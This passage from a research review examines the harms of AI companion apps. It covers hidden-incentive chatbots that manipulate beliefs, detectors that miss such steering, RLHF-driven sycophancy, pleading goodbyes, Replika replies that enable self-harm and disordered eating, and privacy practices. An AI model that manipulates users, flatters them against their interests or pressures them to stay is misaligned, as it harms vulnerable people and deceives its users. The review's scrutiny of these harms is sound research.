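However, the neutral farewell closed the conversation, while all the other answers invited a reply. The experiment didn't include an answer that invited a reply without emotional pressure, such as "Before you go, shall I save your recipe?", so we can't tell how much of the extra time came from the pressure and how much from the habit of answering when spoken to. The participants had also known the character for only 15 minutes, and they said goodbye because the researchers had told them to. Guilt explained none of the effect, as one would expect after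 so short a time, but it might explain much more in someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

### Advice with a hidden purpose

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how people's beliefs changed after getting advice from a chatbot with an undisclosed aim. The 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

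The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions. Some versions had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent, extracting data or selling something. Others had a hidden incentive meant to benefit the user, and the rest had none. Versions with either kind of incentive also received manipulative tactics, including guilt, flattery and false urgency. Within each type, some chatbots could draw on a profile of the participant's personality, values and circumstances.

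Participants whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief it was promoting (odds ratio 2.01). If 30% of people would have moved that way anyway, for example, doubling the odds would raise the figure to about 46%, not 60%. That is still a sizeable effect for a conversation of a few minutes.

Participants' beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting movement in either direction and including people whose chatbot had no hidden incentive. The typical change was close to zero, but a few people changed their ratings a great deal. Some of the movement is probably noise, since people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice.

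Whether the beliefs were harmful is also debatable. Two of the statements were that AI can provide emotional support and that AI tools can benefit learning. A person could come to accept either for good reasons. Shen and colleagues rightly chose mild topics to protect their participants, but as a result, "moved towards the harmful belief" sometimes describes a change that many teachers or doctors would not worry about.

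They ran several existing tools for detecting manipulation or dishonesty on all the conversations, and almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which was weakly correlated (0.14). This may be their most useful finding for regulators, because it means a company couldn't use the fact that such a tool flagged nothing to show that its chatbot isn't steering anyone. A filter that flags guilt trips and false urgency could still be worth having, because such tactics are objectionable even when they fail.

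Shen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Sahand Sabour and others, in which people who talked to an AI with a hidden aim moved towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. An AI given only the hidden aim was nearly as effective as one also given explicit psychological strategies. If this holds, banning particular tactics would achieve little as long as the company could still set the aim.

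### Political persuasion in and out of the laboratory

Researchers have run far larger experiments on politics than on companionship. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers three experiments with almost 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The successful methods worked largely by getting models to present more information, but they also made that information less accurate.

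Other experiments compare chatbots with people. Noels and colleagues review live debates in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and more persuasive when it had a few personal details about the person it was debating. Evidence on personal tailoring is mixed, since another study in their survey found that messages aimed at particular kinds of voter were no better than good generic ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was also more persuasive than expert persuaders.

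In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the persuasive conversation took place. A November 2026 field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, shows how much this matters. Researchers built their own chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four ordinary weeks, which gave people time to get used to the chatbot and come to trust it, some participants' chatbots began covertly promoting universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The researchers had picked a topic on which they expected people's views to be easy to change.

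Eight weeks of covert persuasion by the modified chatbot shifted attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 SD. At the end, some of the people who had used an unmodified chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD. The first effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the second would move them to about the 64th. The covert campaign had such a small effect mainly because basic income rarely came up in conversation.

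This is reassuring about politics, but less so about companions. People seldom ask a chatbot about basic income, whereas Dana often talks to Sam about her sister, her job hunt and her evenings. A company that wanted to influence her view of those things, or of Sam himself, would have many chances to do it.

### Separating good reasons from manipulation

A shift in attitudes of a third of a standard deviation may be the result of a good argument rather than manipulation. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a newer paper in which AI talked people into such beliefs. Measuring belief change alone doesn't show whether people were persuaded by good arguments or manipulated. If manipulation means influence that is hidden, or that exploits weaknesses instead of giving reasons, an experiment has to vary those features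 separately from the conclusion the chatbot argues for.

Few experiments do so. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* checked the accuracy of the models' claims, so it could distinguish informing people from misinforming them. But as the example of the martini drinker's friends showed, manipulators can use accurate facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly gave some chatbots instructions to persuade with information. This can show whether those instructions change a chatbot's effect, though a chatbot given them may still select its facts misleadingly.

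The basic-income experiment had both a covert and an open condition, but people in the open condition were also certain to hear the arguments, while those in the covert condition mostly didn't. In the hidden-incentive study, no chatbot disclosed its incentive. If one version had said, "The company that runs me earns more if you invest," and people had then been less persuaded by the same arguments, concealment would explain the difference. Without that comparison, it remains possible that some participants simply found the chatbot's reasons convincing.

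The goodbye experiments come closest to isolating manipulation because the companion's replies, such as "I exist solely for you," give users almost no reasons to keep talking. The experiments did not compare these replies with an innocent invitation to stay, but it is still hard to describe their effect as rational persuasion.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy can influence people without any hidden aim, because the chatbot pushes them further in a direction they already favour. The usual explanation begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's choices between replies. The model that learns to predict those choices, called the reward model, gives every reply a score r. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

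P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose response A agrees with the user, response B politely disagrees, and people choose A 55% of the time. Perhaps they can't check which response is right and agreement sounds competent, so their preference needn't come from vanity. The reward model will score A about 0.2 higher than B, which looks trivial.

Next, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, then at the theoretical optimum the odds of giving reply A rather than B are multiplied by:

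e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4, so a model that was equally likely to agree or disagree before training would agree 88% of the time afterward. These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach the optimum exactly, but they show how a slight preference among human raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Most people's quarrels with their relatives are ambiguous, and Li and colleagues expect over-agreeableness particularly in ambiguous situations.

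Not all warmth is flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues found validation in more than half of the messages from each of the four assistants they tested, but validation can be true, as when an assistant tells a grieving person that their sadness makes sense. It becomes sycophantic when the model would have given the same response to someone who was in the wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its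 replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

This could easily happen when Dana quarrels with her sister. If Sam tells her she has done nothing wrong, she may put off the phone call that would have ended the argument, and she will probably think Sam gave good advice. Her approval could then become training data for the next version. However, Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone in the following weeks.

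Physical robots may have the same problem. *Robotic Sycophancy*, a scoping review of 23 studies, warns that robots running on sycophantic models could have too much influence on people's decisions, and proposes ways to measure this.

### From the laboratory to a chosen companion

Some effects of persuasion outlast the conversation. Noels and colleagues describe experiments in three countries in which short AI dialogues changed people's voting preferences and policy views, and part of the change lasted more than a month. But these were open arguments about politics. The hidden-incentive study measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, and the goodbye experiments ended within ten minutes of the farewell. We don't know whether people who stay a little longer after saying goodbye will use the app more in the following months, or tire of the tactic and delete it.

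Participants in these experiments also talked to an agent they had not chosen, and they were usually paid to do so. People who choose a companion may be easier to influence because they trust it and tell it more, or harder to influence because they have seen its habits before. Selection complicates this further, because users who can't stand a clingy character will leave. A company that looks only at its remaining customers will therefore find that they don't mind the clinginess, though some of them may be the people most susceptible to its pressure.

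Flattery is probably a bigger problem when people can choose their chatbot. Experimenters assign participants to a sycophantic chatbot, but outside the laboratory people can pick one that agrees with them, and Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred that kind. The basic-income study suggests that choice makes covert persuasion less of a problem, because people who are free to talk about anything mostly talk about something else.

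A better test of goodbye pressure would randomly assign consenting users of a real companion app to characters that either plead with them to stay when they say goodbye or let them leave, and would track the users for several months. It would record their sleep and time with other people as well as their minutes in the app. The companies that run these apps are in the best position to do this, since they already have the users and control the characters, but they would have to publish results that might cost them money.

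## Studies of real conversations with companion apps

Conversation records can show what companion apps write to people who chose to use them, but the records are hard to get. Researchers have collected screenshots that users posted online, asked users to donate their chat histories, and had software pose as a user. OpenAI could analyse its own records. Each method captures a different selection of conversations, which strongly affects how common a problem appears.

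### What Replika users posted

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for users of the app. They downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, and extracted the text from the screenshots, which gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. They coded a random 2,000 by hand, looking for replies that upset the user or could plausibly lead to harm, and had GPT-4o code the rest. About 29% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour by Replika. The researchers sorted it into six categories and 13 behaviours:

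| Category | Share of harmful cases | Behaviours |
|---|---:|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False or misleading claims |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinions (3%) |
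| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on people, or implying it |

Some of these labels are misleading. "Privacy violations" includes Replika's claim to have sneaked into a house with a hidden camera, so we can learn little from this category about how the company handled users' data. "Misinformation" includes both the claim that the French Open is a golf tournament and "I don't feel like an AI anymore", so we can't tell how often Replika deceived people about itself. The figure for manipulation is probably too low. When a user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. Zhang and colleagues classified this as "control", but many philosophers would call such an appeal to affection manipulative.

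Some replies fail in a different way, by disregarding what the user said. One user wrote that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday. A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it might also be better at manipulating people.

The total is also uncertain. The human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 23%, which implies that GPT-4o flagged harm in nearly 30% of the rest. Since the 2,000 were a random sample, GPT-4o probably flagged harm more readily than the coders did.

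### Four roles in a harmful exchange

Zhang and colleagues also asked who started each kind of harmful exchange and whether Replika took part directly or only encouraged it. This gave them four roles:

| | Replika takes part directly | Replika encourages or tolerates it |
|---|---|---|
| **Replika starts it** | Perpetrator: a user asks what it has learned about them, and it answers, "You're a failure" | Instigator: it brings up smoking and says that it has always thought it was cool |
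| **The user starts it** | Facilitator: a user wants to drink heavily, and it says that helping would be a pleasure | Enabler: a user talks about jumping off a building, and it responds with enthusiasm |

The distinction is useful because the roles need different safeguards. A filter on Replika's own words might catch the insult, but the system has to detect danger in the user's messages to avoid enabling a suicidal user. The roles are harder to tell apart in role-play, where Replika "helps" someone drink only by writing more text.

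Zhang and colleagues suggest that an AI bears the most responsibility when it is the perpetrator of a harm. But software can't be held to account, and its developer isn't necessarily less responsible in the other cases. A company that knows distressed people use its product arguably has a stronger duty to prevent replies that encourage a user's suicidal thoughts than to prevent insults.

### How sharing skews the sample

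People post conversations they find funny, touching or alarming. In one popular game on r/replika, users gave the character a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do, so some of the violence in the sample probably came from people trying to test the app or entertain the forum. Screenshots also leave out earlier messages that may have prompted the reply.

A small difference in how often people share ordinary and harmful exchanges would matter little, but a large one could account for the headline figure. Suppose that 1% of all exchanges are harmful, and people are 40 times as likely to post a harmful one as an ordinary one. Harmful exchanges would then make up about 29% of posts:

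(0.01 × 40) / (0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The factor of 40 is invented, and the real one is unknown. It may also vary between types of harm, because people may be more willing to post about a bizarre insult than about having followed bad advice on an overdose. The ranking of the categories is therefore no more reliable than the total as a guide to ordinary use.

The sample is much better evidence that these behaviors occur than of how often they occur. Zhang and colleagues classified 1,678 cases as sexual misconduct, including advances that continued after users had told Replika to stop. Even if many of the classifications are wrong, this was more than an isolated fault.

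### Donated conversations

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses longer chat histories rather than selected moments. The chats came from an earlier study, in which 167 of 303 surveyed Replika and Character.AI users agreed to donate their conversations. Nguyen and colleagues excluded people who supplied only screenshots. They also excluded 41 transcripts that were entirely role-play, because what a user writes for a fictional character may not express the user's own feelings. This left 114 transcripts from 110 adults.

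Users with the most intense relationships may be the least willing to let strangers read about them. Many of the histories were also too short to show reliance developing. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the average history spanned 92 days, but the median was 0.1 days, or less than two and a half hours.

The researchers drew up two lists from earlier literature, one of 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and one of 35 relational harms. They use "emotional overreliance" to mean something close to emotional dependence, but the term also covers reliance that grows more intense. A relational harm is a bad outcome that the relationship with the AI causes or worsens. Dana's misery counts as a relational harm if she is miserable because Sam seems to have lost interest in her, but not if she is miserable about her job search and tells Sam so.

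Three to five people coded each transcript independently, and a code was kept only if most of them accepted it. They found at least one reliance behaviour in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user messages (9.8%). The percentage of transcripts is higher partly because a transcript counts if even one message in it shows reliance. They found relational harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

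Five transcripts contained 60.7% of the messages coded for reliance, and two of those five contained 43% of the total. The message counts therefore reflect a few intense relationships much more than typical users.

### Does confiding count as overreliance?

The 63.2% figure also depends on what the researchers included in their list. A message could receive several codes, so the coded messages contained 1,711 instances of reliance behaviour:

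| What the user does | Instances | Transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shares their private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusts its personal advice or judgment | 201 | 22 |
| Depends on it for comfort or support | 178 | 16 |
| Defers to it about feelings or important personal decisions | 87 | 13 |
| Gets upset when it steps out of its role | 42 | 8 |
| Shows emotions that its words brought on | 32 | 9 |
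| Fears losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 26 | 3 |
| Is hurt by its behaviour or apparent rejection | 24 | 6 |
| Describes it as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 7 | 4 |
| Feels less need for other people | 5 | 5 |
| Struggles to stop using it and keeps returning | 1 | 1 |

Sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion make up 1,065 of these instances, or 62%. It takes little to qualify for either category. The codebook's example of sharing private life is a user who says their parents have been fighting and it has been hard on them. Dana would qualify for the first category once she told Sam she was nervous about an interview, and for the second if she told him he was her friend.

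Neither behaviour is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy, and Nguyen and colleagues say that disclosure and companionship aren't inherently harmful. They argue that such behaviours become more informative when they occur alongside dependence or distress. That is a good reason to record them, but it also means 63.2% is a poor estimate of how many users rely too much on a companion.

Leaving out these two behaviours would reduce the instances to 646. The percentage of transcripts could be as low as 19%, since 22 transcripts contained trust in the AI's advice, or as high as the original 63%. We can't calculate it exactly because the published table doesn't show which behaviours occurred together.

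A stricter count might include only deference, claims that the AI is irreplaceable, reduced need for other people, and difficulty stopping, which come closest to the researchers' own definition. These account for 109 instances in between 13 and 24 transcripts, or 11% to 21% of the total. Other readers could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, for instance by including some messages coded as dependence.

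However, the stricter count probably misses cases, because someone can use an app compulsively or stop seeing friends without ever telling the chatbot. Confiding is easy to find in a transcript because it consists of writing personal things to the AI.

### Telling reliance from harm

Nguyen and colleagues listed reliance and harm separately to see whether the two occur together, but the lists overlap. The list of harms also includes "dependency" and "attachment", which account for 24 of the 117 instances. Dependency was the harm that most often accompanied the reliance behaviour "emotional dependence". This pairing partly reflects how the researchers defined the two codes, so it is weak evidence that dependence leads to harm.

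More than half of the harm codes were for negative emotions (anger, distress or sadness). Some of these harms had little to do with excessive reliance. When a man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, it asked for his name, which left him angry and more distressed. A more capable chatbot might have avoided upsetting him, but it might also have given him more reason to keep using it.

Other cases are open to interpretation. One user said that comforting talks with a companion had made them realise how lonely they were. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this as a negative emotion associated with the relationship, but the realisation might also have been useful. Another user became upset when a chatbot recommended therapy, because she couldn't afford it, though the recommendation may still have been sound.

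Only one of the 117 instances, a divorce, concerned a user's wider social life. Before discussion, the coders had agreed on only a third of their decisions about the code for this category. Such losses mostly happen outside the conversation, so finding only one doesn't show that they are rare. The overall rate of harm is also imprecise. Even if the 114 transcripts had been a random sample, the true share containing harm could plausibly be between about 6% and 17%.

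### Can software detect reliance?

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether LLMs could detect the 14 behaviours. They ran three models on their own computers so that no private conversations went to an outside company. Each model answered yes or no for one behaviour at a time, and could see up to five messages before and after the message it was judging.

They judged the results mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the detector finds):

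F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup reached an F1 of 0.70 or more and passed a test of overall balance. The detectors never found a reduced need for other people or difficulty stopping, two of the clearest signs of overreliance, but the coders had found only six instances of these in total, so there was little to test on. Some of the best scores also rest on very few examples. Users feared losing the AI, for instance, in only two transcripts.

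The test made detection easier than it would be in practice, because one in five messages contained the behaviour. The best detector for emotional dependence had a precision of 79% and a recall of 78%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the messages without it. In the full set, only 178 of 12,726 messages showed emotional dependence. At the same error rates, the detector would correctly flag about 138 of them and wrongly flag about 635 others, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct. The detector might do better in practice, because half of the test messages without the behaviour were deliberately difficult.

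Whether this is good enough depends on what a company does with an alarm. Having Sam ask Dana what she thinks before giving his own opinion would be fairly harmless, but cutting off her access on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. Nguyen and colleagues argue that automatic detection alone should never trigger a drastic response, and they warn that monitoring could become surveillance. A company could also use its records to identify the most attached users and sell them things.

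### Simulated users in risky situations

Researchers can avoid reading private conversations by simulating users. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played nine characters. Eight were men and women with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. A clinical psychologist reviewed the character descriptions.

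Each character first got to know a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend, then raised a series of risky subjects. A second program checked that the character stayed in role. GPT-5 judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies to be harmful, and its safety judgments matched human ones in 87% of the 250 cases that the researchers checked. The rate varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Harmful replies |
|---|---:|
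| Extreme exercise to make up for eating | 62.5% |
| A vow to skip meals | 56.2% |
| Drinking to cope with flashbacks | 56.2% |
| Risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Withdrawing from people while depressed | 46.9% |
| Violent fantasies about revenge | 31.2% |
| Financial disclosure | 7.6% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Panic over a minor mistake | 0% |

The harmful replies were usually warm. When a character said she planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised its support and praised her self-awareness. It told a depressed character, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." About 91% of its replies were supportive or mirrored what the character had said, while only 1.4% refused a request or set a limit. After a character announced a dangerous plan, about two-thirds of the replies were harmful.

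This resembles the sycophancy that experimenters have found in general assistants, but the stakes are higher. It also shows that a harmless tone does not reliably indicate a safe reply.

None of the replies about active suicidal thoughts were harmful, whereas some of the Reddit excerpts showed Replika encouraging suicide. The company may have improved its safeguards since 2023, but the two samples are too different to establish that. Each rate is also based on few conversations. Each subject specific to eating disorders had only two, one with a woman and one with a man.

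The overall figure of 15.2% largely reflects the researchers' choice of subjects. It would have been lower if they had tested only anxiety and higher if they had tested only eating disorders. When Juneja and Lomidze ran the same scenarios on Character.AI, they found harm in 35.7% of replies, but they tested just two of its many characters. Simulated users may also be unusually persistent, because their instructions keep them on the dangerous subject, while a real person might get bored, change the subject or log off.

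### What OpenAI found in its own records

OpenAI has far more conversations than any outside researcher could collect. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over three million of them alongside the month-long trial with the MIT Media Lab. The two organisations announced the work in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which they wrote jointly.

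In the main analysis, OpenAI used LLM classifiers to check each conversation for signs such as loneliness, possible dependence, affection or pet names. No one at OpenAI read these conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels. This protected users' privacy but meant that nobody could check whether a surprising label was right. The researchers had tested the classifiers on only a small set of internal examples, and they acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes.

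One study focused on voice conversations and compared a random group of voice users with people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The heavy users showed more emotional signs on every measure. But most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English showed any given sign rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

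Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users, and a minority said they regarded ChatGPT as a friend. In the much smaller group with both survey answers and classified conversations, those who called it a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, although people chose whether to answer the survey.

These results don't show how many ChatGPT users are emotionally dependent. The researchers deliberately selected heavy users, and a request for comfort isn't evidence of dependence. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a problem affecting one in a thousand would have involved 400,000 people.

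The company's records also show how easily conversation data can mislead us about causes. In a separate set of almost 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice increased these signs. The difference in the records probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

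### Frequency, cause and severity

The four samples answer different questions:

| Sample | How often does it happen? | What causes it? | How serious is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted excerpts (Zhang and colleagues) | Unknown, because people choose what to post | Often unclear without the earlier messages | Shows some of the worst replies, and sometimes the user's immediate reaction |
| Donated transcripts (Nguyen and colleagues) | Rates for a small group of volunteers | Coders can only judge from the text | Shows distress that users put into words |
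| Simulated users (Juneja and Lomidze) | Rates for the chosen scenarios only | Shows which messages tend to get harmful replies | Shows how dangerous a reply could be, but not its effect on anyone |
| Provider records (Phang and colleagues) | Best for comparing large groups of users | Unclear without an experiment | Labels reveal little about the consequences |

The percentages from these studies can't be combined or ranked because they measure different things. The 29% from Reddit is a share of posted excerpts, the 10.5% is a share of donated transcripts, and the 15.2% is a share of replies to invented people. A news story that reported any of them as the rate of harm in AI companionship would give readers almost no information about their own risk.

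Both the donated transcripts and OpenAI's records show that emotional use is concentrated in a small number of people. A study with a small random sample may therefore include none of the people at greatest risk. Safeguards are also harder to target. A reminder shown to every user would mostly reach people who don't need it, but a company would have to monitor intimate conversations to find the heaviest emotional users.

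Following heavy users over time doesn't by itself explain why they are different. Phang and colleagues tracked them for up to three months and found that most changed little, while small groups showed more or fewer emotional signs over time. ChatGPT might have drawn some people in, but the researchers couldn't tell from OpenAI's records whether those people had also lost a job, ended a relationship or been bereaved.

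## Audits of apps and privacy findings by regulators

OpenAI could study millions of conversations because it stores what people type, and the makers of companion apps hold similar records. Articles on AI therapists mention privacy more than any other concern, but outsiders rarely see how a company handles what users confide. They can read its policies and test its app, and regulators can also demand answers.

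### What a companion gets to know

If Dana types "signs of drinking too much" into a search engine, the search company learns that someone is curious about alcohol. If she tells Sam, "I've been drinking since the museum turned me down, and my sister has noticed," the app's maker learns about the habit, when it began and that her sister has noticed. Sam will probably ask how she feels, and she will probably answer. Because the app has a memory, its maker can combine this with what she said last month. It could use the result to train a model, choose advertisements or work out when she is most likely to pay for a subscription.

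For *Me, myself and AI*, a report for the Autonomy Institute, Muldoon and Mullally (2025) surveyed 1,160 people aged 18 to 24 in the UK, and 31% said they had shared personal details with an AI companion. But 40% had asked one for emotional advice or therapeutic support, so at least 9% had sought that kind of help but did not report sharing personal details. Some may have taken "personal details" to mean a name or an address.

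In the same survey, 48% said they would be comfortable discussing their mental health with a "confidential" AI companion, but they might not be comfortable with one whose maker reuses what they say. The survey also can't show whether an agent's warmth leads people to disclose more, as some ethicists argue, because that would take an experiment.

Muldoon and Mullally also monitored app usage and estimate that English-language companion apps had more than 68 million monthly users worldwide in October 2025, including 16 million on an average day. They added up figures for 65 apps on Google's store and 20 on Apple's, so anyone who used two apps counts twice. The estimate doesn't measure how much people confide in the apps.

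### One confided fact, from message to training data

A detailed account of what can happen to a message appears in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision of Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) against Luka, the maker of Replika. Luka had described the process in a letter to the authority in May 2023. If Dana's app worked the same way, her remark about drinking would go through five stages:

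1. Reply: the model analyses her message and generates an answer based on the latest messages in the conversation.
2. Storage: the company keeps the message in an encrypted database that Amazon hosts in the United States. Luka gave no time limit, only "a period sufficient" for conversations to continue smoothly.
3. Selection: if Dana marks Sam's answer with a reaction such as "love" or "offensive", or rates the conversation "sad", an automated tool sends her rating to the company's servers, along with a snippet of the conversation for context.
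4. Cleaning: the company removes names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, then shuffles the snippets.
5. Reuse: the company labels the snippets and uses them to evaluate and fine-tune its model and to build filters against inappropriate replies. Human reviewers take part in this work.

Luka told the authority that it did not use personal data to develop its model, because the cleaned snippets no longer identified anyone. Whether a snippet identifies someone depends on what it contains. Dana's sentence contains nothing on Luka's list of identifiers, so a stranger who read it would learn little about her, but her sister would recognise her at once. A longer snippet that also mentioned her town and her last employer might identify her to many more people.

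The remark is also about the sister, who may never have used the app or agreed to anything. Replika's privacy policy at the time had a section on "people mentioned in the chat", so Luka knew it held information about them.

Luka also wrote that it did not use conversations for advertising or marketing and shared them only with essential service providers. All of this is the company's own account, and parts of it are out of date. *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, notes that Replika's 2023 terms described models the company hosted and trained itself, but by March 2026 the terms referred to other companies' models. A message like Dana's may therefore now also pass through another company's systems.

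### What auditors found in the apps

In February 2024, the Mozilla Foundation's *Happy Valentine's Day! Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart* gave an early warning about privacy in eleven apps. Muldoon and Mullally write that over 90% of these apps sold user data to third parties, and that one collected information about sexual health and prescribed medication. But Mozilla's reviewers relied on the apps' written terms, which can show that a company reserves the right to sell data but not that it has sold any.

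*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, also examined how the apps behave. The team listed over 130 apps and picked the five most widely used that simulate relationships with highly customisable characters: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 a researcher followed the same script on each app, creating an account and a character, trying the free features, then buying and cancelling a subscription. The team recorded every session, and two people independently annotated the later rounds for each app.

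Several features encouraged users to reveal more personal information or use fewer privacy protections. Replika began with a long survey that included questions about mental health. It also showed users the character's "diary", and some entries seemed designed to get them talking about particular subjects. Linky suggested that users turn off their VPN, a tool that hides their internet address. The team also found a default setting that made users' profiles public.

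European law gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as information about health. Luka had argued to the Garante that users share such information spontaneously and have therefore given explicit consent to its use. The survey makes this argument hard to accept, because the app asks about people's mental health before they start chatting.

The apps also made money from users' relationships with their characters. Replika, Linky and Paradot had levels that tracked the relationship and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others. When the tester wrote that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." This is only one message, but it resembles the goodbyes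 De Freitas and colleagues recorded, and in this case the company stood to lose a paying customer.

The team counted 276 dark patterns across the apps, from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. These totals can't be used to rank the apps by how manipulative they are, because annotators have more to find in an app with more screens and features. The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276, often over whether ordinary marketing counted as a dark pattern. In the policy brief, the researchers treat the presence of such features as sufficient evidence of the designers' intent. The audit can't support that claim, because its definition of a dark pattern applies whether or not the designer intended harm.

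### What the policies permit

The researchers also compared each app's terms and privacy policy with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Under the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and have a legal basis for each use, such as the user's consent or the need to fulfil a contract. A company outside the EU that serves people there must usually appoint a representative in the EU. The main findings were as follows:

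| App | Governing law | Use of personal data | EU representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | California | Treats AI training as necessary to provide the service; bases marketing on consent, but later calls it an opt-out | Yes, in Germany |
| Linky | Singapore | Allows "any purpose"; similar clause on training | None found |
| Paradot | California | Unclear whether "learning from your interactions" includes training | None found |
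| HiWaifu | The GDPR "may apply" | Unclear whether messages go to third parties | None found, though there is a UK contact |
| Nomi | Maryland | Allows "any purpose" | None found |

A clause that allows data to be used for "any purpose" would let a company use Dana's remark about drinking to train a model, target advertisements or decide when to offer her a discount. The GDPR doesn't permit such an open-ended clause.

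In 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it trained its model on the basis of its "legitimate interest", and that users could object to any use of their data that wasn't necessary for the service. If training now counts as necessary, users can't refuse it and keep using the app. The researchers doubt that treating training as necessary is lawful, since Luka could provide conversations without training a model on them.

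All five companies acknowledge tracking users and using data for advertising, but they do not make clear what this covers. A company could keep its promise not to share conversations and still tell advertisers when someone opens the app and how long they stay, and that information alone might reveal that the person is lonely at night.

The terms of all five apps imply that users are responsible for their own safety and for what the model writes. On every app except Replika, the company can change its terms immediately and without notice, so a user could read the policy before confiding in a chatbot and be subject to different rules a month later.

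Privacy policies don't establish what companies actually do. A company may break a strict promise or never use a broad permission it gives itself. Policies are better evidence of what companies fail to tell users, which is a fault in itself because people can't easily exercise rights they haven't been told about. To find out whether a conversation reached an advertiser, auditors could trace the data leaving a phone, but once it reached the company's servers, they would need access to the company's systems or a witness from inside to follow it further.

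Some users care a lot about being remembered. A Nomi user interviewed for Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024) called the app's lasting memory key to her relationship with it. Rauh and colleagues found users complaining in Google app store reviews that their companions forgot things, including one who was tired of constantly reminding a character on Linky. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to store more data, even if they don't plan to sell it. Letting users see and delete individual memories might preserve most of the benefit with less risk, but Paradot's testers had to pay just to view theirs.

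### The Italian case against Replika

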